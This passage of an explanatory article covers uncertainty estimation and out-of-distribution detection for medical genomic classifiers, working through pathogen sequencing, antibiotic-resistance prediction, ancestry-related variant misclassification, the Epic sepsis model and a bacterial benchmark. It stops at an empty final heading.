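# Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Genomic Classifiers in Medicine

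## Genomic classifiers and the meaning of uncertainty

A genomic classifier is a computer program that assigns a measurement of DNA or RNA to one category from a fixed list. In medicine, the categories might be species of bacteria, types of tumour, or "harmful" and "harmless" for a change in a gene. Developers train the program on examples whose category they know, and laboratories then run it on samples whose category is unknown. Eventually those samples include something the training examples did not represent, such as a newly discovered bacterium, a rare tumour, a patient from a population that was never recruited, or data from a different sequencing machine. The program usually returns an answer anyway, often with a high probability. Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are techniques for recognising when such an answer deserves little trust.

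### Four kinds of input

Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces and output each piece as a read, a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A read classifier predicts which organism each read came from, making millions of these predictions per sample.

The other inputs take more preparation. Gene expression counts start from RNA, the working copies that cells make of their active genes. The laboratory counts how many reads match each gene, producing a list of roughly twenty thousand numbers for each sample. A classifier can use these numbers to predict, for example, the tissue where a tumour began. A methylation profile gives the share of DNA copies that carry a small chemical tag, called a methyl group, at each of many fixed positions in the genome. Tumours keep much of the tag pattern of the cells they grew from, so the profile helps pathologists identify the tumour type. A variant is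 a place where a patient's DNA differs from a reference genome, and a variant classifier estimates whether the difference causes disease.

The consequences of a classification error differ widely across these inputs. A misclassified read is one among millions, and the other reads can outweigh it. A methylation profile represents the whole tumour, and a single variant can settle a diagnosis, so an error in classifying either can misdiagnose the patient.

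### One sample, from spinal fluid to report

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, whatever organism it came from, so a doctor can test an undiagnosed patient with a suspected brain infection without guessing the cause in advance. *Validation of an integrated metagenomic pipeline combining optimized wet-lab processing* (Victorsen, Knutson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for spinal fluid at the University of Minnesota. Technicians split the fluid into a DNA part and an RNA part, shake the DNA part with beads to break open tough bacterial cells, and remove some of the human material. The sequencer must produce at least 10 million pairs of reads. Software discards short and poor-quality reads, sets aside those that match the human genome, and deletes duplicates.

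Classification starts only after this. A program called Kraken2 compares short stretches of each remaining DNA read with a database of known genomes and assigns the read to an organism or group. A second program, Kaiju, does the equivalent for RNA viruses. The pipeline then excludes any bacterium with fewer than 200 DNA reads and any DNA virus with fewer than 3, because extraction kits and reagents contain stray DNA. The remaining organisms go into three report categories. The top category holds those whose share of the reads is five standard deviations above their average in earlier samples presumed free of them. The second holds organisms that rarely turned up before, and the third holds the rest.

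The signal from a pathogen can be tiny. *Trends and Developments in the Detection of Pathogens* describes the well-known case of a 14-year-old boy for whom months of tests, including a brain biopsy, had found nothing. Of 3,063,784 reads from his spinal fluid, 475 came from the bacterium *Leptospira*, and targeted treatment controlled the disease.

People still review the software's findings. Benoit, Brazer and colleagues (2024), in *Seven-year performance of a clinical metagenomic next-generation sequencing test*, report on 4,828 spinal-fluid samples at the University of California, San Francisco, of which 14.4% were positive. In another 10.6%, the software found organisms that the laboratory director judged to be possible or likely contamination. The director could also report a pathogen whose reads fell below the threshold if it fitted the patient's records. Among the university's own patients,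 the test found 63.1% of infections and gave a correct negative in 99.6% of cases without one. The median time in the laboratory was 3.7 days. Showalter, Messacar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Metagenomic Next-Generation Sequencing Assay for Cerebrospinal Fluid*, report about 2 days for the commercial version, though three of the seven authors work for the company that sells it.

Read thresholds protect against contamination but do little about organisms missing from the database. Kraken2 can leave a read unclassified when nothing matches, but a read from an unlisted bacterium may well match a listed relative. Enough such reads will pass any count threshold, because requiring more reads helps against random errors, and these errors consistently favour the same relative.

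### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A classifier is trained on pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is its true class, one of *K* training classes. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats these pairs as draws from one process. An in-distribution input is another draw from that process, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For its work on bacterial DNA, which supplied the field's standard benchmark, the paper narrows the definition of OOD to inputs whose true class is not among the *K*.

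The general definition covers two situations that call for opposite responses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish them by their usual names, covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the labels valid, as when a noisier machine sequences a familiar bacterium. Semantic shift introduces new classes, so every label the classifier can assign to them is wrong. A laboratory would mostly want the classifier to classify correctly despite covariate shift, but under semantic shift the only useful response is a warning.

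How far an input is from the training data also matters. Human DNA given to a bacterial classifier is far-OOD. A new genus closely related to a known one is near-OOD, which makes it harder to detect and easier to give a plausible but wrong label. Such cases are not rare. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

### Why softmax leaves no room for "none of these"

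Most neural classifiers finish in the same way. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities of the *K* known classes always sum to one, which leaves none for an unknown class. The largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, can therefore never fall below 1/*K*.

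Suppose a network classifies reads as one of three bacteria, and a read gets the logits (5, 1, 0). Softmax takes their exponentials, 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, and divides each by the sum, 152.1, so the first bacterium gets 148.4/152.1 = 0.976. Another read gets (−5, −9, −10), which looks like weak support for all three. The exponentials are now tiny, but so is their sum, and the first bacterium gets 0.006738/0.006907 = 0.976 again. The second set of logits is the first with 10 subtracted from each, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and the factor cancels. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves that subtracting any constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax therefore removes the information about how well any class fits and keeps only how much better the best class fits than its rivals.

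One can try to recover the lost level directly from the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, whose negative it calls the energy. For the two reads above, the logarithm is 5.02 and −4.98. The paper also compares two real images. The one from a familiar collection has a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a logarithm of 11.19, while the foreign one has 0.99 and 7.11. In tests with a network trained on small photographs, the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of foreign ones when based on softmax confidence and 33% when based on energy.

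That is a real gain, but a third of the foreign images are still accepted. The usual training loss is a function of the softmax output, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't force the level of the logits to track how closely an input resembles the training data, although it often does. When it doesn't, energy fails along with softmax. *CORE* (2026) points out that no score based only on the logits can detect an OOD input with confident logits.

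A more basic problem is that a network only has to learn the features that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share a feature the model uses to identify trucks. Similarly, a network trained on two bacteria could rely on GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C. It would then confidently assign a third bacterium with the GC content of the first to the first class, however different the rest of its genome.

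Adding a class for "anything else" works if the developers can guess what kinds of input will turn up. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

### Measuring confidence and detection

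A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the reads it labels with confidence 0.9 should have the right label. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. If one bin holds 600 reads with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another holds 400 reads with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends on how one draws the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

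They add a more serious warning that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under distribution shift. This is almost true by definition for a new bacterial class, where accuracy is zero and any confidence the classifier gives is therefore error. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) states that temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all the logits by one constant, improves calibration on in-distribution inputs but does not prevent confident answers on OOD ones.

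OOD detection needs its own measures. A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold on the score divides accepted inputs from flagged ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

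The false positive rate at 80% true positive rate (FPR80) describes a single threshold instead. If in-distribution inputs count as the positives, FPR80 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 80% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues use this convention at 95%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a false positive as an in-distribution input that the detector rejects, so readers have to check the definition before comparing figures. The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a collection of texture photographs, energy had a better false positive rate than softmax confidence (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (0.852 against 0.885).

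AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Here, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Precision depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of OOD reads and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. With 1,000 reads of each kind, it flags 800 OOD reads and 100 familiar ones, a precision of 89%. With 100 OOD reads and 10,000 familiar ones, it flags 80 OOD reads and 1,000 familiar ones, and precision falls to 7%. AUROC is the same in both settings. Ren and colleagues test on equal numbers of the two kinds, so their AUPRC figures apply to the first setting and would not carry over to a laboratory where new organisms are rare.

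### Ambiguous, unfamiliar or wrong

People who ask whether a classifier is "uncertain" may be asking whether the input is ambiguous between known classes, whether it is unlike the training data, or whether the prediction is wrong.

The standard vocabulary divides uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data or overlap between classes, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as what would remain even if the true class probabilities were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and it should shrink with more training data. When five networks trained on the same data classify a read, the uncertainty is aleatoric if all five give even odds between two genera, and epistemic if three confidently predict one genus and two confidently predict the other. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention"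 because the same uncertainty can be either kind depending on the choice of model and features. *JUCAL* also notes that measuring additional features of each input can reduce the supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty.

An older genomic tool, *microclass* (Liland, Vinje and Snipen, 2017), separates the first two questions unusually well. It classifies bacteria by the 16S gene, which bacteria share with small differences in sequence. The program counts eight-letter words in a sequence and computes a log-probability for each of 1,774 genera. It then reports two scores. The *d*-score is the gap between the best genus and the runner-up, corrected for sequence length. The *r*-score measures how many standard deviations the best genus's log-probability lies from what is normal for members of that genus. In terms of the softmax example, *d* is the part that softmax keeps and *r* is close to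 the part it discards.

The *d*-score relates to ambiguity. The classifier assigned the wrong genus to 11% of fragments of 120–150 letters and 1% of fragments of 450–500 letters, so a longer read removes much of the uncertainty that looks irreducible in a short one. Ranking fragments by *d* separated wrong labels from right ones with an area under the curve of 0.92–0.93. Every genus in that test was in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether *d* works on new genera.

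The *r*-score was lower, on average, for sequences from unfamiliar groups. Its mean was −0.1 for sequences from known genera. When Liland and colleagues removed a genus from training and then classified its members, the mean fell to −13.5, and when they removed the whole phylum, a far broader group, it fell to −19.5. Some members of the removed genera still had positive scores because a neighbouring genus was so similar, which is an example of the near-OOD problem in a very simple model.

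A classifier can also label an unfamiliar read correctly. When Liland and colleagues corrupted 5% of the letters in reads from known genera, most of the reads had *r*-scores that marked them as unrecognised, but the classifier still assigned more than 90% to the right genus.

| Read | Ambiguous between known genera? | Unlike the training data? | Wrong genus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from a stretch unique to one known genus | No | No | Rarely |
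| Clean, from a stretch that two known genera share | Yes | No | About half the time |
| From a known genus, with 5% of letters corrupted | Sometimes | Yes | Under 10% of the time (Liland and colleagues) |
| From a genus absent from training | Sometimes | Yes, though a close relative can hide it | Always |

Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the first question. The third involves both kinds of uncertainty, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a separate task, selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains when an error is likely. Using ambiguity to answer the second question works poorly. Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores could distinguish photographs that show several objects, which are in-distribution but hard to label, from photographs of new classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

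Epistemic uncertainty seems a natural answer to the second question, and *probly* (2026) describes OOD detection as the most common proxy test for it. Li and colleagues object that a model with unlimited data on its known classes would have no epistemic uncertainty about how to separate them, but could still receive inputs from outside those classes. In their experiment with three image classes, a Bayesian last layer (one that keeps a range of plausible weights) got worse at OOD detection as the training set grew. The argument is sound for uncertainty over a fixed list of labels, but it has less force where training data are scarce, as they are for many rare organisms and tumours.

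*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of their answers to approximate the true class probabilities. The best method depended on whether the task was to detect OOD inputs, choose which examples to label next, or estimate how far the model's predictions fell short of the best possible ones. A high AUROC for OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that the same uncertainty score will catch mistakes on familiar bacteria.

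## How data shift after release and what errors cost patients

A classifier's training data stop changing on the day its developers finish it, but the samples that a laboratory receives do not. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), the chance of meeting input *x* together with true class *y*, helps to separate the kinds of change. It splits in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

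In this notation, covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), and semantic shift adds new values of *y*. Label shift changes *p*(*y*), the class frequencies, as when a drug-resistant strain becomes common. Concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), so the same input now has a different correct answer.

A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, because the inputs have not changed. Label shift is nearly as hard to detect from a single sample, since each input looks familiar and only the class proportions have changed. Comparing whole batches of samples might reveal label shift.

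| Cause | What mainly changes | Could a detector that sees only inputs notice? |
|---|---|---|
| New species | The list of classes | Yes, unless a known relative is very similar |
| New strain of a known species | The inputs, and often the link between lineage and label | Only if the strain's whole lineage is unfamiliar |
| Tumour type missing from the reference set | The list of classes | Yes, if its profile is distinctive |
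| Patients of under-represented ancestry | The inputs, because these patients carry variants that the reference data lack | For new variants, but not for a familiar variant with a wrong label |
| New sequencer, laboratory or sample preparation | The inputs | Often, though the classifier may still label them correctly |
| Contamination | The link between finding an organism and the patient being ill | Only if the contaminant is unlike every known class |
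| Passage of time | Any of the above | It depends on which |

### New organisms, tumours and contaminants

The way researchers split their data determines which shift they measure. In *Bacterial species identification using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry and machine learning techniques*, Mortier, Wieme and colleagues (2021) identify bacteria from mass spectra, fingerprints of a cell's proteins, using almost 100,000 spectra from more than 1,000 species. One of their tests uses strains from the training data that were freeze-dried and regrown, so that only the preparation differs. Another uses new strains of familiar species. A third uses species absent from training, and scores how well the classifier detects that they are new instead of scoring the labels. An ordinary random split resembles the first test and gives little information about performance on the other two. A tumour type missing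 from the reference set is equivalent to a new species, and rare types are most likely to be missing because developers need several examples of a type to train on.

The San Francisco laboratory director had to recognise contamination case by case. The classifier may identify contaminating DNA correctly, in which case the error lies in concluding that the patient is infected. Bacterial DNA from a reagent is real and often comes from a listed species, so a detector can't be expected to flag it. Ren and colleagues point to another kind of contamination, DNA from the bacteria's human, plant or fungal host. This DNA is far-OOD for a bacterial classifier, so a detector could catch it.

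### Resistance predictors and bacterial lineages

Some classifiers predict from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic will work. They fail on new data in several ways, even though no class other than "resistant" and "susceptible" can appear.

Bacteria multiply by copying themselves, so when a strain that has acquired a resistance gene spreads, the other distinctive features of its genome spread too. A classifier can then learn to predict resistance from features that have nothing to do with it. Yu, Wheeler and Barquist (2025), in *Biased sampling driven by bacterial population structure confounds machine learning prediction*, measured this effect with more than 24,000 genomes from five species and resistance results for 27 antibiotics. They divided each species into clades, the major branches of its family tree, and trained classifiers on deliberately biased samples, for example by removing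 all the resistant members of one clade and keeping the susceptible ones. They then tested the classifiers on 20 resistant and 20 susceptible genomes from that clade.

AUROC was much lower than after a random split. Classifiers trained on only the susceptible members of the clade tended to call its resistant members susceptible, and those trained on only the resistant members made the reverse error. Adding genomes from all the other clades raised AUROC but did not remove these one-sided errors, so enlarging a collection without filling the gap helps only partly. Classifiers trained on separate clades relied on almost entirely different genes and mutations. Real collections are rarely this biased, but the same errors appeared when the clade's training sample contained both resistant and susceptible strains in unequal proportions.

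An OOD detector probably would not have flagged these genomes. The classifier had seen close relatives of every test genome, but the link between clade membership and susceptibility had changed. Yu and colleagues add that lineage can be a good guide where every member is resistant. It stops working when a resistant strain emerges from a previously susceptible lineage, which is the event that surveillance most needs to catch.

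Some models still perform well on new data. *High-risk antimicrobial resistance genomic traits in multidrug-resistant Salmonella across China's food chain* held out whole lineages during development, then tested its models on isolates collected in 2021–2022 and on a separate dataset from Guangdong province. Performance largely held up in both. The study attributes some loss in the Guangdong data to a different share of resistant strains. Two years is a short period for testing change over time, but the result suggests that accounting for lineages during development can prevent much of the loss in performance.

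### From England to East and West Africa

In *Generalizability of machine learning in predicting antimicrobial resistance in E. coli*, Nsubuga, Galiwango and colleagues (2024) trained eight kinds of model on *E. coli* from England and tested them on isolates from Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria. Much else changed along with the country. The African isolates included stool samples from herding communities and their cattle, hospital samples, and strains chosen because they make enzymes that destroy drugs such as cefotaxime. Partly because of this selection, 92 of 108 African isolates (85%) resisted cefotaxime, compared with 115 of 1,428 (8%) from England.

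The accuracy of one cefotaxime model, LightGBM, fell from 92% to 45%. It looks like a collapse, but the change in class frequencies is enough to explain it. In England the model found 33% of the resistant isolates and, judging by its precision, correctly cleared about 98% of the susceptible ones. Applying these rates to the African mix gives an expected accuracy of

$$0.33 \times 0.85 + 0.98 \times 0.15 \approx 0.43$$

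So a model that recognised each class exactly as well as before would still have dropped to about 43%. The real trouble was already there in England, where the model missed two-thirds of resistant isolates. Accuracy hid this, since answering "susceptible" every time would also have scored 92%. (The article's text and its results table disagree in places, but the table's figures for this model fit the sample counts.)

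For ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic, AUROC fell from 0.74–0.86 in England to 0.38–0.58 in Africa, which is roughly guessing. Class frequencies cannot explain this drop because AUROC doesn't depend on them. For ampicillin, a third drug, the paper reports 94% accuracy for logistic regression on the African data, but 166 of the 175 isolates were resistant, so predicting "resistant" every time would have scored 95%.

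A detector might well have flagged many of the African genomes as unusual, but it could not have shown that resistance was ten times as common. Measuring resistance requires culturing a sample of local isolates and testing them against the drug. The study also cannot show how much the change of sequencing laboratory contributed, because the place, the hosts and the method of collection changed too. Measuring that effect would require sequencing the same isolates in both laboratories.

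*A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* reports the same problem in *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a cause of hospital infections. Three of its resistance models became less sensitive on an external collection from Asia but remained highly specific. The study suggests geography, strain mix, annotation and labelling as possible reasons but could not separate their effects.

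### Patients missing from the reference data

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500 and sometimes kills young athletes. Laboratories look for a causal variant in the patient and then test relatives for it. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) searched the records of a leading Boston laboratory for supposedly causal variants that were too common to cause the disease. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients, five of African ancestry and two of unspecified ancestry, received reports that called one of two such variants pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Another six patients had reports that listed one of these variants as uncertain or disputed. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign. The errors came from people interpreting published evidence without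 machine learning, but a classifier trained on that evidence would repeat them.

The problem began with the control groups in the studies that first linked the two variants to the disease. These groups had 85 and 100 people, and neither study set out to include people of African ancestry. One of the variants, MYBPC3 G278E, appears on 1.57% of gene copies in Black Americans and 0.0122% in white Americans. A control group of 200 white Americans has 400 gene copies, so the chance of seeing the variant at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000122)⁴⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 20 of the 200 are Black Americans, the chance rises to about 49%, close to the 50% that Manrai and colleagues found by simulation.

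Comparing how common the variants were with how common the disease is could also have exposed the mistake. Manrai and colleagues identified five supposedly causal variants that were common in the general population, and the most common occurred in 27.1% of Black Americans. If one person in 500 has the disease, fewer than 1% of that variant's carriers would be ill, even if every patient carried it.

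An input-based detector would not have helped, because both variants were on the list of known causes. Wrong labels also persist. In 2016, the Human Gene Mutation Database, an expert-curated reference, still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing.

A separate problem arises when the inputs themselves shift because patients carry variants that are absent from the reference data. Manrai and colleagues compared 61 people of African ancestry in the American Southwest with 85 people of European ancestry in Utah. In the MYBPC3 gene, 66 positions varied only in the African-ancestry group and 15 only in the European-ancestry group, even though the African-ancestry group was smaller. A laboratory whose reference data are mostly European will therefore find unfamiliar variants more often in Black patients.

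Software that predicts whether a variant is damaging may not close the gap between ancestry groups. *Genomics of pediatric cardiomyopathy* reports on a study of 528 children with heart-muscle disease. Those of European descent with the hypertrophic form were 4.38 times as likely as controls to carry a rare variant that the software classified as damaging, but African American patients showed no significant excess. One explanation is that the software misclassifies harmless variants as damaging more often in people of African ancestry, which would hide a real excess. A smaller group of patients or different causes of disease could produce the same result, so this is only weak evidence of a software problem. Whatever the explanation, knowledge of dilated cardiomyopathy, a related heart-muscle disease, still comes mainly from people of European ancestry, according to *Geographical and Ethnic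 Heterogeneity in Genetic Dilated Cardiomyopathies*.

### A sepsis model already in use

A well-known failure outside genomics shows how widely hospitals can adopt a model before anyone checks it independently. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to much of the US hospital industry, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and staff would have had to assess eight of those patients to find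 one case of sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. This is closest to concept shift because the definition of *y* changed, and the patients' data could have looked normal.

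Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies. In 2022 Epic released a redesigned version that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

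That is a clear improvement, but hospitals still need to check the new version locally. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy another hospital's threshold. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

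### Errors with unequal costs

Accuracy counts every error the same, but some errors harm patients more than others. Missing a pathogen can let a treatable infection get worse, as it had for months in the boy with *Leptospira*. If a classifier names the wrong tumour type, the patient may be treated for a disease they don't have while the real tumour grows. A needless referral usually leads to another test, some delay and some worry.

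Suppose doctors had used the cefotaxime model to choose drugs for patients infected with the 108 African isolates. It would have missed 57 of the 92 resistant infections and needlessly ruled out cefotaxime in about 2 of the 16 susceptible ones. Assuming that every infection was resistant would have missed none and needlessly ruled out the drug in all 16. If a missed resistant infection does *w* times as much harm as a needless change of drug, the total harm is 57*w* + 2 with the model and 16 with the blanket assumption. The model therefore does more harm if *w* exceeds about 0.25, and hardly anyone would set *w* lower than that. In England, the same calculation gives roughly 77*w* + 29 for the model and 1,313 for the blanket assumption, so the model does less harm unless *w* exceeds about 17.

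Reasonable people could disagree about whether *w* is above or below 17. Using a stronger drug when it is not needed also harms future patients, because it encourages resistance to that drug too.

Overall accuracy is especially uninformative for rare dangers. *HantaWatch* (Nanayakkara and Pokhrel, 2026) presents a system that ranks hantavirus sequences for expert review. Because a model can be highly accurate while missing the rare records that matter, Nanayakkara and Pokhrel also choose among models by how many dangerous records each one misses. Experts have limited time, so the system cannot flag everything. Even the improved sepsis model produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within the next 12 hours, and staff who face that many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

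False positives in genetics can harm a patient's relatives as well as the patient. Manrai and colleagues describe what follows when a laboratory mistakes a harmless variant for the cause of cardiomyopathy. Relatives who carry the variant face years of heart screening and may have to give up sport. Those without it may be told they need no further checks, even though the real cause of the family's disease is still unknown. A young athlete with ambiguous symptoms might even receive an implanted defibrillator that offers little benefit.

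These harms are part of why AI safety researchers study distribution shift. Ren and colleagues point out that calling a healthy sample pathogenic, or a pathogenic one healthy, can be extremely harmful. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which treats distributional shift as one cause of accidents in machine-learning systems. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) cites the same paper on the dangers of confidently wrong decisions. It then shows that if the true answer for an unfamiliar input could be anything, a classifier's safest choice against the worst case is to give every class equal probability.

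Their worst case in medicine is a patient whose cancer needs a completely different treatment from the one the model suggests. They acknowledge that unfamiliar classes are often related to known ones, in which case equal probabilities may be too cautious. A new bacterium misclassified as a close relative may well respond to the same antibiotic, so the error would do little harm. But the relative's usual drug can also fail if the new bacterium has picked up a resistance gene, however genetically similar the two are.

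## The bacteria benchmark and how an ordinary classifier fares on it

Testing an OOD detector requires reads from known organisms that were absent from the classifier's training data. Ren and colleagues built such a test from 11,672 bacterial genomes downloaded from a public American database in September 2018.

The classes are genera, groups of closely related species. Ten count as known: *Bacillus*, *Burkholderia*, *Clostridium*, *Escherichia*, *Mycobacterium*, *Pseudomonas*, *Salmonella*, *Staphylococcus*, *Streptococcus* and *Yersinia*. Ren and colleagues cut the genomes into reads of 250 letters, a common length for current sequencers, and took 100,000 reads from each known genus for training. They then divided all the data by date.

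| | Genomes from before 2011 | 2011 to 2016 | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known genera | Training | Tuning | Testing |
| Genera first seen in that period | None | 60, for tuning | 60 others, for testing |

The dates imitate the conditions a real classifier faces. A laboratory that built one at the start of 2011 could train it only on genera already sequenced. Five years later, it would receive both new strains of those genera and genera not yet sequenced in 2011. The benchmark includes both, so a detector has to accept unfamiliar strains of *Salmonella* while flagging new genera. Hiding a random selection of genera would also test whether a detector flags new ones, but it would ignore any systematic difference between bacteria sequenced early and those sequenced late.

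A genus's "discovery" date here is the date of its earliest genome in the database, which can be much later than when a microbiologist first described it. Researchers tend to sequence dangerous bacteria first. Many of the later genera, such as *Sulfitobacter* and *Roseovarius*, live in the sea and would seldom turn up in a hospital sample.

### Softmax confidence on new genera

The ordinary classifier in this test is a small convolutional network. It compares each stretch of a read with 1,000 learned patterns, each 20 letters long, and keeps the strongest matches. Another layer combines these matches, and softmax converts the result into ten probabilities. The classifier identified the correct genus for 81.6% of the tuning reads from known genera, compared with 10% expected from random guessing.

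Its confidence is much less useful for telling whether a read belongs to any of the ten classes. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.634, so a random known read gets a higher confidence than a random read from a new genus only about 63% of the time. The FPR80 was 0.669, compared with 0.8 for guessing. Ren and colleagues also tried the entropy of the ten probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and got the same AUROC, so using all ten probabilities instead of only the largest did not improve the overall ranking.

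DNA seems to be harder than the images researchers usually use to test detectors. In the same study, softmax confidence separated photographs of animals and vehicles from those of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.910. House numbers look nothing like animals, whereas the new bacterial genera are scattered among the known ones on the evolutionary tree, and their DNA uses the same four letters.

The weak result is not limited to these 60 genera. Bai, Ren and Sun, in *MLR-OOD*, trained similar networks and added three test sets. One has newer genomes from the same bacterial genera, another has viruses that infect microbes, and the third has plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The networks again gave known bacteria only slightly higher confidence than unknown ones. With viruses and plasmids, they tended to give higher confidence to sequences from unknown classes, so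 a laboratory that discarded low-confidence reads would tend to discard known sequences and keep unknown ones.

### Genetic distance and detectability

To check whether near-OOD genera are harder to detect, Ren and colleagues represented each genus by one randomly chosen genome. For each pair of genomes, they counted how often every short DNA sequence of a fixed length occurs, normalised the counts, and calculated how dissimilar the two sets of counts were. This measure, called $d_2^S$, does not require aligning the genomes, and earlier studies had found that it tracks evolutionary distance. They defined a new genus's distance from the training data as its distance to the nearest of the ten known genera.

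More distant genera were easier to detect, but the strength of this relationship depended on the detector. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.570 for the likelihood ratio, the method that the benchmark's creators proposed, and 0.277 for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of 20 separately trained classifiers. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for about 32% of the variation in AUROC between genera for the likelihood ratio and 8% for the ensemble. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because representing a whole genus by one genome adds noise.

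The scores for individual genera are odder than the correlations suggest. *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia* are the closest to the training data, and the likelihood ratio barely beats guessing on them, with AUROCs of 0.514 and 0.535, as expected for near-OOD inputs. The ensemble does much better on both, with 0.807 and 0.866. But it scores only 0.306 on *Dietzia*, which is farther from the training data. That is much worse than guessing and means the networks were usually more confident about *Dietzia* than about the bacteria they had trained on.

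Taxonomy is a likely explanation. *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia* belong to the same order as three of the ten training genera, while *Dietzia* belongs to the actinobacteria, a phylum that includes only one of the ten. The AUROCs below are averages of the published scores over all the test genera in these two groups.

| Test genera | Relatives among the ten known genera | Likelihood ratio | Ensemble of 20 classifiers |
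|---|---|---|---|
| *Leclercia*, *Lelliottia*, *Plesiomonas*, *Tatumella* | *Escherichia*, *Salmonella*, *Yersinia* | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| *Dietzia* and ten other actinobacteria | *Mycobacterium* | 0.72 | 0.50 |

A read from *Leclercia* resembles three known genera, so the networks divide their probability among them and confidence drops. A read from *Dietzia* resembles only *Mycobacterium*, so the networks assign it to that genus with high confidence. Softmax would be expected to produce this pattern because it keeps only how much better the best class fits than the others. If this explanation is right, whether a classifier's confidence exposes a new bacterium depends partly on how many of the bacterium's relatives the developers happened to include. Retraining without *Salmonella* and *Yersinia* would test this directly, since *Leclercia* should then become harder to detect.

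### What the scores mean for 10,000 reads

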